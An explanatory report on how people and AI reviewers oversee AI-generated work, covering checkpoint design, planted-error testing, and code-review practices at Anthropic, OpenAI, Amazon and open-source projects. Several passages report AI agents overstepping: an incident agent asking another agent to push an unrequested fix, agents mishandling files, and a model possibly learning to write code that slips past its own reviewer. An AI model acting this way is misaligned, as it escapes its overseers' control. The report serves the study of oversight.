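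Most of the discussion was about reviewing the agent's code afterwards. Developers found the code hard to follow because they hadn't written it. Asking the agent for a correction created more work because the agent might change other parts of the program, so they had to read everything again.

They coped by taking four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and passed tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed outputs and summaries for anything odd, and they trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

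Relying on tests is the most defensible of the four. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the product's designers wanted. That is reasonable, but those conditions are hard to meet. Some developers also had agents write the tests, and Dhanorkar and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI-written fixes passed their tests but didn't work. A consultant who approved the warehouse report because all its footnote links open would be taking the same shortcut.

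Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Their interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. People who give agents longer tasks may have to watch them more closely.

Overseeing AI can also be dull. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors for three months on a university statistics course where an AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymized conversations a week and comment on how the assistant had behaved. The tutors found this repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. The researchers used the comments to update the assistant only once.

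After about two months, Faas and colleagues updated the assistant and added five features for tutors. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors, receive responses to their comments and send messages to students. They most valued the sharing page and the filter, which let them choose more interesting conversations, but were still unsure whether their work mattered.

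The tutors also gave contradictory feedback, and one noticed that they had judged the same behavior in opposite ways in two chats. They asked for a common standard because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can display a standard and help people discuss it, but someone responsible for the system has to choose it. Otherwise, the choice is left to whoever is reading the conversation.

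The study was small, the tutors had the new interface for only about three weeks, and the researchers studied how the work felt, not how many errors they caught. But an instruction like "check for accuracy" also leaves reviewers to decide what to check. One reviewer may accept a forecast if its sums are right, while another may reject it because the growth rate is optimistic.

### Design choices and their evidence

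Organizations have many ways to strengthen a checkpoint, but researchers have tested only some of them, and seldom on office documents.

| Design choice | How it can fail | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | The owner can't change the workflow | Expert opinion |
| No passing on of unchecked work | People tick the boxes without checking | Expert opinion and surveys |
| Authority to stop | Using it hurts the reviewer's own results | Expert opinion and documented failures |
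| Risk tiers | Someone puts a dangerous task in a low tier | Expert opinion; conflicting hospital evidence |
| Independent second reviewer | The second reviewer already knows the first one's answer | Studies of nurses; a test of AI reviewers |
| Sources attached to claims | The source is real but doesn't support the claim | Experiments on explanations, not on source links |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | People enter a careless guess | Experiments with mixed results |
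| Approval tied to one version | Every small edit needs a new approval | Expert opinion and court cases |
| Planted errors | They don't resemble the real ones | Experiments on visual search |

*HAIF* requires a named person to be accountable for each AI output before it enters a delivery process, crosses a team boundary or informs a decision. It argues that if accountability belongs to "the process", nobody has enough incentive to keep the checks working. The owner need not read every output, but someone must validate the work, record where it came from, and fix or openly accept any remaining faults before it counts as finished.

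Such a rule would require the sender to check the work first, as many of the code reviewers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues wanted. It must still allow honest requests for help. In the experiment with the AI "employee", managers who asked for a second review had often missed most of the errors, so a ban on passing work along could have made things worse.

*HAIF* also makes it much easier to reduce an AI system's independence than to extend it. A team needs three, five or eight review cycles, depending on the level, before extending it. Any team member can reverse the extension immediately after a critical error, without formal approval. *HAIF* presents the numbers of cycles as estimates, and nobody has tested them.

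A right to stop the work means little if it is too hard to use. The consulting firm BCG describes organizations where reviewers must do tedious paperwork to show that an output is wrong, and some where policy requires them to accept the output. naviHealth's reported targets would have had a similar effect. Gaube and colleagues say an overseer needs authority, skill and the willingness to intervene.

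*HAIF* assigns tasks to risk tiers according to how well defined they are, how easy the result is to verify, how much harm an error could do, and how well the AI has done that kind of task before. In the second tier, a person reviews every output. In the third, people check a sample of outputs, starting at 20%.

Sampling catches repeated errors much more reliably than isolated ones. If the same outdated fuel price appears in ten reports, a random 20% sample has about an 89% chance of including at least one. For an error in only one report, the chance is 20% (author's calculation). Sampling is therefore a good way for the systemic layer to find a faulty source, but it wouldn't protect the one wholesaler whose report contains an invented demand figure.

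Hospitals have long experience with second reviewers, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies of the practice. They report that nurses performed over 90% of required double-checks in one setting, but only about 1% of the checks were independent. Most were "primed", meaning the second nurse already knew the first nurse's conclusion, and primed checks brought no significant benefit.

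*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, describes how such checks arise. The hospital required two signatures, but nurses were short of time and colleagues, so the check was "performative at best". One nurse reasoned that the dose had been right on Wednesday, so it was still right today. The nurse may well have been correct, but a second signature given for that reason added no new evidence.

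A firm could use AI as the second reviewer. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The systems evidently miss somewhat different errors, so a second one can help. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a person who used every system might have to read many mistaken objections.

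*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, cautions that agreement among configurations from one model family isn't independent evidence. A developer in the Microsoft study trusted a result more when two different agents agreed on it. That is sensible up to a point, but both agents could have relied on the same wrong web page. For the warehouse report, the second reviewer should get the question and the sales data before seeing the first reviewer's verdict.

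*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. That is another reason to link a demand figure to its row in the sales table.

However, a real source can give a false claim undeserved authority. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls this "legitimacy laundering" and recommends that systems display the exact supporting passage, separate evidence from inference and show any conflicting sources. BCG similarly recommends that systems give evidence against their own answers. If software reports that a permit application is complete because all the documents are there, it should also mention that one of them may be unfinished. Both recommendations are expert opinion. A model that missed the rival's depot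 when writing the report may also miss it when listing objections.

Reviewers can also commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. According to *AI Watchdog*, experiments on one-off decisions found that this and similar interruptions reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But three such measures failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. The wording of a prompt may matter too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, people overrelied on the AI least often when prompted about its assumptions and most often when given "what if" prompts.

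Hopkins wants each approval tied to a specific version, so that later changes are visible. Software can do this by recording a digital fingerprint of the approved file. The fingerprint won't match if anyone later changes a word. After a spelling correction, the reviewer can check only the differences between the two files instead of rereading 40 pages. The software should compare the files directly, because an AI agent's summary of its changes may leave some out.

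**Planted errors.** Airports add fake weapons to luggage scans, which is useful partly because real weapons are rare and people tend to miss things they rarely see. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, managers also use the fakes to measure screeners' performance.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether such fakes improve the search for real targets. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among L-like shapes. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. The researchers added displays for which they knew the answer and gave students feedback on each. Some students saw 50 added displays that all contained a T, while others saw a mix of displays with and without one. With these additions, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays,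 and false alarms stayed rare.

In a second experiment, students searched for two different letters, and the benefit was greater for whichever letter appeared more often in the added displays. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets help only if they closely resemble the real ones. If the same applies to documents, a firm that plants only fake citations will make its reviewers better at spotting fake citations but not at noticing that a report omits a competitor. Finding a letter on a screen is very different from judging a forecast, though, so someone would need to repeat the experiment with reports.

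### Why a low refusal rate proves nothing

Nominal review is review that is recorded as done but could not have found or stopped an error. It can be hard to detect from outside. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that reviewers with more work than they can handle keep approving it, so output looks normal. They may approve in batches, or judge a submission by the sender's reputation. People outside the organization then suffer the consequences of the missed errors.

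Suppose reviewers refuse 2% of an AI system's drafts. If the system makes errors in a fraction *q* of drafts, and reviewers refuse a fraction *r* of the bad drafts and *f* of the good ones, the refusal rate is

*qr* + (1 − *q*)*f*.

If reviewers never refuse a good draft, a refusal rate of 2% could mean that 2% of drafts are bad and reviewers catch every one, or that 20% are bad and reviewers catch a tenth of them. In the second case, 18% of all drafts go out with an error. For this reason, Kasneci and Kasneci warn against confusing a strong model with ceremonial review. A high refusal rate proves little either, since reviewers may be rejecting good work.

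BCG suggests comparing how often reviewers reject answers with the error rate in tests before launch. If 20% of answers are expected to be wrong based on the tests and reviewers flag only 5%, the gap needs investigating. Reviewers may be approving too readily, but real requests may also be easier than the test questions.

Planting errors in drafts gives a more direct estimate of how many bad drafts reviewers miss. Suppose that in one month reviewers find real errors in ten drafts and catch 16 of 20 planted errors. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, there were probably about 12 or 13 bad drafts, of which two or three got through. If they had caught only 4 of the 20 planted errors, there would probably have been about 50 bad drafts, of which 40 got through (author's calculation).

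Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. A reviewer who catches 16 of them could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 56% to 94%, so about one to eight bad drafts could have got through. The planted errors must also be as hard to find as real ones, because planting only blatant errors will overstate the reviewer's detection rate. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts detected 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four.

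*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a way to test a checkpoint with a planted error. The organizer establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy, introduces one known error, and records the time and information available to the reviewer. The verified copy also makes it easier to remove the error before the work reaches a client.

A short review time can expose some nominal reviews, because nobody can check a 40-page report in 90 seconds. A long review time is less informative, since the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. Recording which sources the reviewer opened may be more useful. The AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment caught 32% of planted errors with one of the nine possible lookups and 48% with three.

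Even so, counting steps can mislead. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted hazards, staff typically dealt correctly with six of eight problems but performed only one of the seven steps in the formal double-check. A manager who looked only at the procedure would have thought they were doing terribly, though the results alone might not have shown that they were skipping most of the double-check.

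Firms should also record what happens after a reviewer refuses to approve work. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), an experiment with AI-assisted social science, counted a researcher's refusal to publish a flawed result as a success because the refusal contained the failure. A firm that counts every refusal as a delay gives its reviewers a reason to approve. It should instead find out whether the objection was right and whether the work changed.

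Finally, a firm can look for defects its reviewers missed through complaints, corrections and thorough audits of approved work. Complaints alone will undercount these defects, since a wholesaler whose new warehouse does poorly may blame the economy rather than the firm's work. Audits should include randomly chosen approvals as well as those that someone is worried about.

For agents, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that both AI monitors and people miss. It also proposes timing three stages separately: from an agent's action to an automatic warning, from the warning to human review, and from review to a fix. Separate timings are useful because a fast warning does little good if nobody reads it for days.

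### Would fewer checks work better?

Each new check is another thing for people to approve by habit. Faas and colleagues write that a gate people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all". This is a serious objection to much of the advice above, especially where AI agents ask permission before each action.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, some of them to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Repeated approval may therefore be a poor reason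 for a tool to give an agent more freedom.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a person for review can make a system less safe, because reviewers tire. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day, five of them dangerous. A tired reviewer who sees all 100 might catch 40% of the dangerous ones, or two. If a filter sends only 30 actions, including four of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer now catches 80% of those four, that is about three. If the detection rate stays at 40%, the reviewer catches between one and two (author's illustration). Fewer checks are safer only if the filter picks the right actions and the reviewer uses the spare time to examine them more carefully.

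One experiment suggests that people may not look more carefully when they get fewer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote their own rules for when an agent should ask permission. Compared with a group that had ordinary approval prompts, they got fewer prompts about actions that went beyond the agent's task, but they also blocked fewer of those actions. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, they had approved 133 when asked. The comparison isn't perfect, because they were asked only about actions their own rules had marked for a decision, but having fewer prompts clearly didn't make them strict.

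Hospital evidence also conflicts. Zhao and colleagues recommend reserving independent double-checks for higher-risk situations. But in *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, those where a second nurse checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors compared with those where a second nurse checked every drug. This does not prove that selective checking causes errors. Units with no double-check did not differ significantly from those that checked every drug, which is hard to explain if the checks made the difference. Units with sicker babies might both use more dangerous drugs and make more errors, and some units may report errors more honestly.

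*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users of agents approve actions automatically more often than other users but also interrupt the agent more often. These users may be saving their attention for moments when something looks wrong, though the finding doesn't show that they prevent more harm. This approach also depends on problems being visible, and the same document reports that Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to wear reviewers out deliberately or show them harmless-looking summaries.

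For an agent that prepares the warehouse report, the firm could drop the approvals for database queries and formatting changes and keep three checkpoints. Someone would set the agent's access before it starts, so that it can read the sales data but can't email the client. The analyst would check the forecast before the agent writes anything based on it. A person would approve the exact file that goes out. To test the change, the firm could plant the same kinds of errors before and after it. If reviewers catch no more of them with three checkpoints than they did with 20, the firm has saved some time but hasn't made the reports safer.

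## How do AI companies check the code their own models write?

The companies that develop AI have mostly handed their coding to models already. Anthropic reported in the prospectus for its stock market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). The average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. An engineer who spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would now need more than 22 hours a day to read the same share at the same speed (author's calculation).

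The prospectus does not define a contribution. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses a stricter measure and reports that the company could attribute to Claude over 80% of the lines merged into production code in May 2026. Company leaders' higher estimates also counted scripts and experimental code. According to the same account, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024, so some of the jump to 45 a quarter later may come from a different way of counting.

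Other companies' figures are even harder to compare, because some cover new code and others cover code that AI helped write. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* lists 75% at Google, more than 65% at Snap and 20–30% in some of Microsoft's projects.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon all sell the kinds of tools they describe using. A company that sells a coding agent has a reason to report that the agent does nearly all of the company's engineering, and no outsider has verified most of the figures below. The companies' admissions of problems are somewhat more credible because they make the products look worse.

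### One change at Anthropic, from plan to release

Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, describes the company's process in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. Suppose a team there wants to let users share a conversation through a link.

The team starts with a plan. Claude compares it with a public catalog of attackers' methods and with the company's own policies and past decisions, then rates the risk. A security engineer used to do much of this work. If Claude rates the risk as low enough, the team can now approve its own project.

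Claude writes the code on a remote machine that can reach only an approved list of internet addresses. This limits the damage if Claude reads a web page with hidden instructions from an attacker. Claude also works from files of secure coding rules. When an agent finds a new type of bug, Anthropic updates the rules so that later code avoids it. Another tool reviews the code for security problems as Claude writes it.

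When the pull request opens, several AI reviewers examine it. Each one looks for a narrow class of problem and can consult records of past incidents. Clinton says narrow reviewers work better than one general reviewer because they don't spread their effort too thinly and can catch each other's mistakes. Conventional scanning software also checks the code. Another round of tests covers rules that must always hold, such as that no user can read another user's data, and triggers extra human reviews. That rule is probably the most important one for a feature that shares conversations.

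Anthropic sorts its code by risk, which determines who can approve a change. Some entire codebases require strict human approval. Elsewhere, Claude can review and merge changes. The company logs every approval with the signals and reasoning behind it, and people later read a sample weighted toward riskier changes.

Before release, a code change runs in a copy of Anthropic's live system. Anthropic is introducing continuous AI scans there for faults that appear only when several services interact. Outside testers also try to break into major new products. If something fails after release, another Claude agent reads the logs, looks for the cause and sometimes writes a fix, but it doesn't have permission to deploy fixes.

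New AI reviewers go through a trial period, which Clinton calls shadow mode. They post comments, but a person must approve them until the reviewer has earned trust. Security staff also test the reviewers by trying to slip malicious changes past them, like the planted-error tests described for human reviewers. Anthropic is right to do this before giving a reviewer any authority. Clinton doesn't report how many of the malicious changes the reviewers caught.

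In one failure of this process, the agent that investigates incidents sent a Slack message after a model upgrade to another Claude agent, which could write code, and asked it to push a fix. Nobody had told it to do this. A human review gate stopped the fix. Clinton concludes that a company should restrict what an agent can access and do, including which other agents it can contact, rather than rely on its instructions or on assumptions about the model's capabilities.

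### What Anthropic's figures measure

The share of Anthropic's pull requests that receive substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54%. Clinton links the rise to growing confidence in the AI reviewers, which must now write a proof that each finding is valid. That requirement should discourage unfounded comments. But the share could also rise because the code has become worse, and it doesn't measure how many defects the reviewers missed.

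Anthropic also tested its AI reviewer on old code and found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site, before they reached users. Because these bugs had done harm, this result is a better measure of the reviewer's value than a count of comments.

The test supports adding AI review much more than it supports removing people, because it included only bugs that had got past the checks in place at the time. Suppose people had caught 90 of 100 serious bugs, and the AI reviewer would have caught three of the ten they missed. The measured catch rate would be about a third whether the AI would have caught all of the other 90 or only half. To find out whether the AI can replace human reviewers, Anthropic would also need to test it on the bugs that people caught.

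Clinton cites the software company Intercom, which automatically approves 19% of its pull requests. Its deployments doubled, while downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35%. Downtime is a better measure than comments because it reflects harm to customers. However, Intercom may automatically approve only its safest changes, and other improvements could have reduced the downtime.

In *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Fung (2026), who directs engineering for the Claude Code team, summarizes the team's old rule as "Humans review everything". Claude now handles style, bugs and tests, while people review matters that need expertise, such as legal risk and security-sensitive code. Fung expects this division of work to keep changing as models improve.

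When engineers on Fung's team had a question about code, they used to find the person who wrote it. Now they ask Claude first, which makes sense when Claude wrote most of the code and can search the records faster than anyone. But the team then has fewer chances to find out whether any person could have answered.

### OpenAI: review everything automatically

OpenAI has an AI reviewer examine every pull request in its internal code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they built the reviewer to avoid false alarms, since developers will ignore a tool that wastes their time. They want it to make comments for which this quantity is as large as possible:

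*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a comment has a 60% chance of being right and would save two hours if it is. Checking it takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15. On average, the comment saves the developer 72 − 10 − 6 = 56 minutes. A comment about style with the same odds, which would save only five minutes if right, wastes 13 minutes on average (author's illustration).

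Under this policy, the reviewer finds fewer real bugs than it could. A clean review therefore means only that nothing met the threshold for a comment. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) reported that some people at OpenAI had already begun to rely on the review as verification and might take a thumbs-up to mean that code was safe to deploy.

About 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written pull requests lead to a code change, compared with 46% on pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's agent Codex. Comments on Codex's code may be wrong more often, or people may find it harder to judge comments on code they didn't write. Trębacz described cases in which she first thought a comment on her own old code was wrong and needed an hour to discover that it was right. The reaction of someone who skims a comment on Codex's code is therefore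 weak evidence of whether the comment is right.

Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on bugs that people had confirmed. It found a larger share of them in human-written code than in Codex's code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less computing time. This matters because the same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code. The researchers watch for signs that the model is learning to write code that gets past its own review. They can't measure this directly, but their indirect measures suggest that the reviewer is still about as effective as before. They also report that fewer merged changes later needed a bug fix, but they don't give a number.

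One OpenAI team went much further and made a rule that no person would write any code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how the team started a product from an empty folder in August 2025. Five months later, the product had about a million lines of code, all written by Codex and merged through roughly 1,500 pull requests. The group directing the work grew from three engineers to seven. They could read pull requests but didn't have to. Codex reviewed its own changes, asked other agents for reviews, and kept revising the changes until those agents approved them.

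Each engineer merged about 3.5 pull requests a day. If the average pull request added 670 lines and a person could carefully read 300 lines an hour, reviewing them all would have taken each engineer nearly eight hours a day (author's calculation). The engineers instead spent that time deciding what to build, turning users' feedback into tests of success and writing rules that software could enforce, such as which parts of the program could depend on which others.

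Poor code still accumulated. The team at first spent every Friday cleaning it up, then gave that job to Codex too. Few checks could block a merge, because Lopopolo thinks that when agents produce so much code, fixing mistakes takes little effort and waiting causes long delays. He adds that this approach would be irresponsible with less code to merge, and that nobody yet knows how well such a program will hold up over years.

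That argument may depend less on speed than on how much harm a mistake would do. The product was an internal test version with hundreds of users at OpenAI and a few outside testers. If it broke, some colleagues were annoyed and Codex fixed it. A missed defect did very little harm, so by the earlier formula little checking was worthwhile. A bank or hospital would need a very different justification for the same rule.

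### Amazon: outages and a disputed sign-off

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, including a six-hour failure that stopped shoppers from checking out.

The *Financial Times* reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) includes both this report and Amazon's reply that these engineers need no senior sign-off. Amazon also published a statement calling reports of new approval requirements false. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, it says, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki.

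Internal documents support part of the original story. The *Financial Times*, which saw two versions of one document, reported that a draft listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone removed the phrase before the meeting about the outages. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, told staff that Amazon would introduce "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the store. NDTV, citing Business Insider, described this as a temporary 90-day reset covering about 335 critical systems.

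There is good evidence that Amazon temporarily slowed down changes to its most critical systems. It is still disputed whether Amazon ever required senior sign-off specifically for AI-assisted work, so that requirement is not an established example.

If Amazon's explanation of the wiki incident is right, a rule about AI-written code would not have caught the problem, because a person made the change. Taking extra care with every change to the checkout system, whether a person or an AI wrote it, would have been more likely to catch it.

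Amazon did confirm another safeguard, which it added after an outage in December 2025. The outage affected a cost-tracking service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, after engineers let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes. Amazon blamed an engineer's overly broad permissions, not the AI. The Stack reports that Amazon then introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" without specifying who counts as a peer. A senior employee told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called the resulting outages small but "entirely foreseeable". Both explanations can be true, because broad permissions are much more dangerous when nobody is watching the agent that uses them.

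An anonymous Amazon engineer quoted in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) said that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". One engineer can't speak for a company with thousands of them, but Amazon's leaders seem aware that the usual statistics wouldn't reveal such a problem. A memo published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) calls counts of AI use, code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" measures because they are disconnected from what matters. The memo favors long-term outcomes, but says that these arrive late and are hard to isolate, and that the counts have so far correlated well with results.

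### Open-source projects: the person who submits it answers for it

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source program. The maintainers who review it usually have no contract with the contributor and can't discipline them for carelessness, so many projects make contributors responsible for checking the code they submit.

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, has long required contributors to add a "Signed-off-by" line certifying that they have the right to submit their code under the project's license. The kernel's guidance on AI assistants forbids AI agents from adding this line, because only a person can make that legal certification. The contributor must review all the AI-generated code, take full responsibility for it, and credit the tool in an "Assisted-by" line.

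LLVM, a project that makes tools for turning source code into working programs, requires contributors to read AI-generated code before they ask anyone else to, and expects them to be able to answer questions about it during review. It also bars AI agents from acting in the project's online spaces without a person's approval. Some projects have refused AI-written code altogether. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned it in 2024 over concerns about copyright, quality and ethics.

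None of these rules proves that a contributor read the code. The kernel's line was designed to settle questions of ownership, and a person can type it under code they have never opened. LLVM's rule is easier to enforce, since a maintainer can ask why a function works as it does and reject the change if the answer is poor. The maintainer is also freer to reject it than a reviewer inside a company, who may have a manager waiting for the code, because an open-source project rarely has a deadline for a stranger's feature.

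These projects and Anthropic hold people accountable for different things. LLVM wants a person who can defend each change, while Anthropic, for its lower-risk code, relies on people who can defend the process that approved the change. LLVM's approach means the project can add only as much code as its contributors can read, a limit that volunteers may accept more easily than a company racing its competitors.

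### Can a second AI do the checking?

If people can't read all the code, a second model can read it without getting tired. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, the best AI system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, and the 11 systems together caught 93. The best system cost about 30 cents a paper, so a firm could easily afford to run several.

What a second reviewer adds depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a fraction *m* of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The share of errors that both miss is then

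*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 9% of the errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 19.5% do. With a correlation of 1, the second reviewer misses exactly what the first one missed, and 30% still get through. A company that assumes the misses are unrelated could let through two or three times as many errors as it expects.

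Litvak found that pooling different systems caught 22 errors that the best single system had missed. But running each general-purpose model three times turned up no additional errors.

All 11 systems missed the same seven of the 100 errors, which is also far more than chance would explain. If the systems had missed errors independently, at the rates Litvak measured, only about one error in 6,500 would have escaped them all (author's calculation). All seven errors were omissions. In one paper, the deleted text included the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and a careful reader would have asked why it was absent. A twelfth similar system would probably have missed the seven errors too.

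Clinton's claim that Anthropic's narrow reviewers "do not share biases and blindspots" seems too strong. Different instructions and background material surely make them notice different things, which rerunning one model does not do. But they are all versions of Claude, and Claude also wrote most of the code. If Claude is wrong about how a payment service handles refunds, it may write that error into the code, and reviewers with the same error may accept it. Models from another company would be less likely to share the mistake, though Litvak's omissions suggest that they can share some.

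More reviewers also produce more comments to sort through. The 11 systems made about 3,600 comments on Litvak's ten papers. Many were duplicates, and some may have identified real flaws that were in the papers from the start. At two minutes per comment, a person would need about 12 hours to read the comments on each paper (author's calculation). Requiring a proof with each finding, as Anthropic does, is a sensible response because it is harder to produce a proof for a false alarm than to assert one.

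Checking a model's code with a different kind of tool can add more than checking it with another model. Marc Brooker, a senior engineer at AWS, gives the example of three computers that must agree on a value. Their messages can arrive in more than 90,000 orders even if none gets lost, and a bug may appear in only one of those orders. Neither a person nor a model can consider every order by reading the code, but mathematical software can rule out whole classes of failure. Brooker (2026) reports in *Project C2* that models combined with such software found over 800 bugs in 22 popular open-source programs, but he does not say how many of those bugs a good model would have found alone. AWS is now offering the method to selected customers.

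Such software can only test code against a statement of what the code should do. On the podcast SE Radio (2026), Brooker argued for making that written specification the center of the work, so that engineers could reason about a program without reading it line by line. People would then review the specification, which is much shorter than the code, but they would still have to notice what it left out. If nobody wrote down that a shared link must stop working when the user deletes the conversation, the code could pass every test and still leave the conversation public.

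Tests can also miss qualities that people care about. Nolan cites research by METR, which found that human reviewers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed a prominent coding test. METR studied older models, and Anthropic says the quality of Claude's code has since roughly matched that of its engineers. But quality here includes whether another engineer can understand and extend the code, which no automatic test measures well.

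A second AI can do much of the checking, particularly for mistakes that are visible in the code and that a test or proof can confirm. It is a poor substitute for a person in judging whether the request itself was wrong or incomplete.

### Is human accountability still central?

Clinton writes that "human accountability is still central" to Anthropic's process, including for code that Claude reviews and merges. People read only a sample of Claude's approvals, so whether this claim holds depends on what those people are accountable for.

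Anthropic can argue that its people answer for the system because they decided which code was safe enough for automatic approval, ran the trial of each reviewer, and set the agents' permissions. These people can have the knowledge, time and power they need to answer for it. A finance director who sets a payment limit similarly answers for it without seeing each payment. Human review of every change can also miss bugs, as it did with those behind the claude.ai incidents.

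Code is also easier than a business forecast to investigate later, when a customer or regulator asks for an explanation. If a shared link exposes a private conversation, an engineer can read the exact change, rerun it and find the fault, even if nobody read it at the time. The logs should also show which reviewer approved the change.

Sampling helps managers find out whether their review process works, but it offers little protection against a defect in any single change. Suppose Claude approves 1,000 changes a week and 2% contain a serious defect. People read a random 5% of the approvals and notice 60% of the defects in them. Their chance of finding at least one defect is 45% in the first week and 91% within four weeks, by which time about 80 defective changes have gone out. If they instead read the riskiest 5%, and those contained half of the defects, they would find about six a week (author's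 calculation). Anthropic's choice to weight its sample by risk is therefore sound, as long as the risk ratings are right.

Critics can reply that this is approval without understanding. There may be nobody at the company who knows why a given change works, and a model wrote the reasons in the log, so they may not be the real ones. Trębacz warned of a point at which "we produce so much code that we stop understanding what is actually happening". An Anthropic employee said something similar about days when everything breaks: "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

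Familiarity with a program matters most when several individually harmless changes combine into a fault. A person who has read the code for years may sense that a feature for sharing conversations will clash with the way the company deletes old accounts. Someone who reads one change in 20 is much less likely to build up that knowledge. Some Anthropic staff already worried about losing the skills they need to critique Claude's work. An engineer can investigate the fault afterwards, but the conversations will already have leaked.

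Anthropic's claim is convincing for codebases where people must approve every change, and reasonable for the design of the automated process. It is much less convincing for an individual change that Claude wrote, reviewed and merged. Clinton also describes engineers as "owning final approval", but for such changes this can't mean that a person read the code and accepted it.

Anthropic has not published the results needed to judge whether that is good enough. Clinton doesn't say what share of merged code no person reads, what share of automated approvals people sample, or how often they find a mistake in the sample. With those figures, an outsider could compare the defects in changes that Claude approved with those in similar changes that people approved. If Claude's were no worse, the critics would have to explain what harm the lack of understanding does. If people have rarely found mistakes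 in the sample, Anthropic would also need to show that they are able to find them. It could test this by planting malicious changes in the sample, as it already does to test new AI reviewers.

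## What does the law require of the people who oversee AI?

Legislators have mostly required human oversight of AI systems that help decide things about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or medical treatment. Few laws require anyone to check an AI-drafted report before it goes out, although a client can still sue over the result. Most organizations largely decide for themselves how much of their AI-produced office work a person must check, as Anthropic does with Claude's code changes.

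### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its main oversight duties on "high-risk" systems. It divides them between providers, who develop the systems, and deployers, who use them. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the central provision, a provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, monitor it, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
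- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

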